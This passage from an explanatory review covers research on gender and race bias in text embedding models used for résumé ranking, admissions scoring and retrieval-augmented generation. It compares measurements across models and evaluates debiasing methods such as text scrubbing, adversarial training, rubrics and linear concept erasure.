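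The models favoured different groups. With Cohere's model, white women were the largest group in the top 10% of résumés 48% of the time, and Black men were the largest 4% of the time. With Mistral's model, white men were the largest group in the top 10% 73% of the time, and white women 5% of the time.

Seshadri and colleagues also took the five top-ranked résumés for a posting, changed the name on each to one typical of another gender or race, and checked whether the résumé stayed in the top five. On average, it dropped out 46% of the time. OpenAI's models were the least stable by this measure. Cohere's model was the most stable, although it most often selected the groups unevenly.

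Much of this instability may have little to do with gender or race. Replacing a name with another from the same group, or adding ten typing errors, sometimes pushed out about as many candidates as using a name from a different group. Removing a gender direction from the vectors would not fix this part of the instability.

### Masculine and feminine forms in five languages

A dataset from the freelance platform Malt uses grammatical gender instead of names to test for bias. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to write 4,019 freelancer profiles, 200 short search queries and 200 longer project briefs. They gave 669 of the profiles a twin that differs only in its gendered forms. In French, for example, "un consultant expérimenté" becomes "une consultante expérimentée".

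They ranked the two versions of each profile separately against the same competitors and calculated three measures:

- Top-10 overlap: among the cases where at least one version reached the top ten, the share where both did.
- Average shift: how many positions apart the two versions were.
- Direction: a score from −1 to 1, where negative numbers mean that the masculine version tends to rank higher.

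In the direction score, the smallest shift has a weight of 1, the next smallest a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose the feminine version ranks 10 places higher in one case, and the masculine version ranks 20 and 30 places higher in two others. The weights total 1 for the feminine side and 2 + 3 = 5 for the masculine side, so the score is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67.

The table shows results for French with the project briefs, except that accuracy covers all five languages. Accuracy is NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most suitable candidates are at the top.

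| Model | Accuracy | Top-10 overlap | Direction | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 base | 0.47 | 0.20 | −0.99 | 525 |
| E5 large | 0.53 | 0.14 | −0.96 | 431 |
| BGE-m3 | 0.53 | 0.59 | −0.36 | 152 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | −0.82 | 198 |
| PPLX Embed 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 122 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.83 | −0.22 | 106 |
| Arctic Embed v2 large | 0.72 | 0.74 | −0.04 | 114 |

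The E5 models shifted most, almost always in favour of the masculine version. Spanish and German showed similar problems. Most of the large shifts were far below the positions a recruiter would look at, so top-10 overlap is the more practical measure.

More accurate models tended to be more stable. In French, the rank correlation between accuracy and smaller shifts across all 11 models was about 0.8 for briefs and about 0.5 for short queries. The most accurate model, Arctic Embed v2 large, also had little directional bias in any language, though its top-10 overlap in Spanish was only 0.53. Model size was a poor predictor of stability. E5 large and Arctic Embed v2 large have nearly the same number of parameters, but their average shifts in French were 431 and 114, respectively.

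One possible reason for the masculine advantage is that a brief written in French may use the masculine job title by default, so a masculine profile matches it more closely. Jouanneau and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models place feminine job titles further from their English translations than they do masculine ones.

In English and Dutch, the top ten did not change with any model, and the average shift was less than one position. This does not contradict the results of Seshadri and colleagues, because the English twins differ by only a few pronouns and leave out names, which changed the résumés' rankings in that experiment. Jouanneau and colleagues caution that a good result is not evidence that a model is fair.

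### How biased decisions pass through an embedding

Many hiring and admissions systems learn from past human decisions. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studies the effects of bias in those decisions. The study used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers embedded the résumés, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts with text-embedding-3-large and kept the first 250 dimensions for each kind of document.

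A linear model predicted applicants' gender from these vectors with an AUC of 99.6%. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing would give 50%. After the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender in the text, the AUC was still 81.3%.

To simulate biased evaluators, they added an average of b points to every man's score and subtracted an average of b points from every woman's. A model trained on the altered scores receives no gender label, but the embedding reveals the probability π that an applicant is a man. The best prediction of the altered score is therefore

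prediction = expected true score + b π − b (1 − π)

Rewriting a woman's application with a man's name and pronouns raises π, and each increase in π raises the prediction by 2b times as much. The average difference between the male and female versions of the same application is

bias = baseline + 2b × (π for the male version − π for the female version)

With text-embedding-3-large, the difference in π averaged 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. A model trained on the unaltered scores had a baseline bias of −0.64 (± 0.56), a slight advantage for the female version. If b is 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points in favour of the male version. As b rose to 2.5, the share of women among the top 20% of applicants fell almost to zero.

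The same happened with an open model, mxbai-embed-large-v1. Its gender AUC was 98.2%, but the difference in π was only 0.67, so less of the bias passed through.

### Replacing the embedding with a rubric

Isley and colleagues propose replacing the embedding with a list of explicit criteria. They worked with the admissions staff to define 396 measures, such as grades in particular subjects and the strength of a recommendation, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 models to extract them from each application. These measures predicted gender with an AUC of only 61.7%. Models trained on them showed almost no bias between male and female versions at any b, and selected the most gender-balanced classes with the highest original scores.

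The models trained on embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately, but the rubric models were better at predicting the original scores. A developer who has only biased scores to test against would therefore choose the wrong model.

The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because the researchers based the rubric on the same scoring guide that the officers had used to produce the "true" scores. A second test avoids this problem by using first-year grades in quantitative courses. The rubric models again selected students with better grades than the embedding models did.

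A rubric also can't correct a bias in how past evaluators weighted legitimate criteria. When the researchers rewarded business, economics and engineering majors, most of whom were men, the rubric models still treated male and female versions of an application alike. But as the reward grew, the classes these models selected had lower original scores, eventually lower than those of the classes selected with embeddings.

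### From the embedder to a chatbot's answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, an embedding model finds documents related to a question and a language model uses them to answer it. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how bias in the embedding model affects the language model's answers. They asked questions whose correct answer could be a man or a woman, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" Their score is the share of documents or answers about women minus the share about men, from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women).

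The embedding model GTE-base scored −0.25 when searching Wikipedia passages. Llama 3.1 405B scored −0.57 without documents and −0.64 when given the document that GTE-base ranked first.

Next, they trained 60 versions of GTE-base for this task with a contrastive loss that rewarded retrieving documents about women. They connected 20 of these to each of six language models. The bias of the answers rose in a straight line with the bias of the embedding model:

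answer bias = s × embedder bias + language model's own bias + error

The factor s is the language model's sensitivity. With Llama 405B, raising the embedding model's score from −0.25 to 0.32 moved the answers from −0.64 to 0, which is balanced, so the change was roughly one for one. The same linear relationship implies that a neutral embedding model would still leave the answers at about −0.36. To get balanced answers, the embedding model has to favour women enough to offset the language model's bias towards men.

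On political questions, where the score compares liberal and conservative views, some language models were much less sensitive to the embedding model's bias. For Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, the published figures imply that only a little over half of a change in that bias carried over to the answers.

Kim and colleagues also tried projection, multiplying each query embedding's component along the embedding of the word "female" by a factor α. They left the document embeddings unchanged. Setting α to 0 removes the component, as Sent-Debias would, and values above 1 amplify it. Amplification could balance the answers too, but it made ordinary search worse. On a set of standard search tasks, GTE-base scored 0.526, the trained versions between 0.519 and 0.528, and the projected versions at most 0.419.

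Their third method, picking at random from the most similar documents, hardly changed the bias, because most of the top eight were about men.

These results apply to a simple setup in which the language model receives one document and outputs one name. Equal numbers of men and women may also not be the right target for every topic. An embedding model trained to favour women to offset one language model's bias could treat men unfairly in another use, such as candidate search.

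Demographic details in the question can also change the answer. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) had three small language models judge the sentiment of texts, with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 retrieving related comments. Adding demographic details to the texts changed the judgement in up to a third of the checks, most often because of racial terms. The language models also receive the added details, so the embedding model may be only partly responsible.

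### What a user can do without access to the model

A customer who gets vectors through an API can still change the text before sending it or the vectors after receiving them. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* compared both options on nine models, using 24,000 synthetic résumés with scores biased by gender. Scrubbing removes names, pronouns and titles from the text. Adversarial training uses a second network to suppress gender information in an inner layer of the scoring network.

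The researchers then checked how many of the 100 truly best candidates each system placed in its top 100. The table shows the gap between men and women in percentage points. Men had the advantage in every case.

| Text | Training | Average of nine models | text-embedding-3-large | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 54 | 49 | 53 |
| Original | Adversarial | 31 | 39 | 35 |
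| Scrubbed | Ordinary | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| Scrubbed | Adversarial | 19 | 11 | 25 |

Scrubbing the text helped more than adversarial training. Combining them was no better on average, though differences of a few points mean little because one candidate accounts for about two points. After scrubbing, gender could still be predicted from text-embedding-3-large embeddings with 80.2% accuracy, down from 99.5%. Scrubbing also can't help a company that has kept only the vectors.

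Another option is to embed a male and a female version of each text and average the predictions. With a linear model, this is the same as averaging the two vectors. When Isley and colleagues tried this, it removed the bias between the versions by design, but it selected fewer women and a weaker class than the rubric did. They explain that the embeddings miss some relevant strengths more common among the female applicants, so the model had been using gender as a proxy for them.

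Linear concept erasure is the simplest choice for stored vectors, since it needs only the vectors and a label for each item in a sample. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied one such method, LEACE, to the output of ten embedding models to remove traces of a text's source or language. In one multilingual search, the share of documents whose counterpart ranked first in the results rose from 0.18 to 0.83. Performance on unrelated benchmark tasks did not decline.

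Gender is harder to remove without side effects, because it correlates with things a user wants to keep. Isley and colleagues also tested vectors in which no number correlated with gender. Any linear model trained on such vectors predicts the same average score for men and women, which penalises whichever group has the stronger applications. The classes selected this way had lower original scores than those selected with the rubric, and a moderate bias remained between male and female versions of the same application. The bias probably remained because the average difference between men's and women's applications includes much more than names and pronouns, so removing that difference does not cancel the effect of swapping names and pronouns.

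### Sent-Debias and FairFil on current models

Sent-Debias would work with output vectors alone, because it needs only the embeddings of counterfactual pairs to find the directions it subtracts. The version in the Python package by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues requires the language model and its tokenizer as inputs, so a customer would have to rewrite that part.

A search engine would need to apply the subtraction to both queries and documents, and rescale the resulting embeddings to length 1 if it ranks by dot product. Directions estimated from single sentences may also fit a two-page résumé poorly. Swapping gender in a French or Spanish sentence requires changing adjectives and job titles as well as pronouns.

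Most of FairFil would work too. Its contrastive term needs only the vectors of the original and swapped sentences. For the training set that Cheng and colleagues used, a customer would have to embed about 366,000 short texts once. The regulariser is harder to reproduce because it uses word vectors from BERT's internal table, which an interface doesn't provide. The customer could instead embed each sensitive attribute word separately, or leave out the regulariser, which made only a small difference to the SEAT scores. But the customer couldn't fine-tune the encoder underneath the filter, a step that recovered most of the lost accuracy in the BERT experiments.

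A search of research papers found no test of Sent-Debias or FairFil on current embedding models. The closest evidence comes from the uncorrelated vectors in the admissions experiment and the projected queries of Kim and colleagues. Neither used directions estimated from counterfactual pairs.

The public dataset from Jouanneau and colleagues would make such a test fairly easy. One could estimate the directions, or train the filter, on the twins from half the occupations, then measure top-10 overlap, average shift and accuracy on the other half. Removing the same number of random directions would serve as a control.
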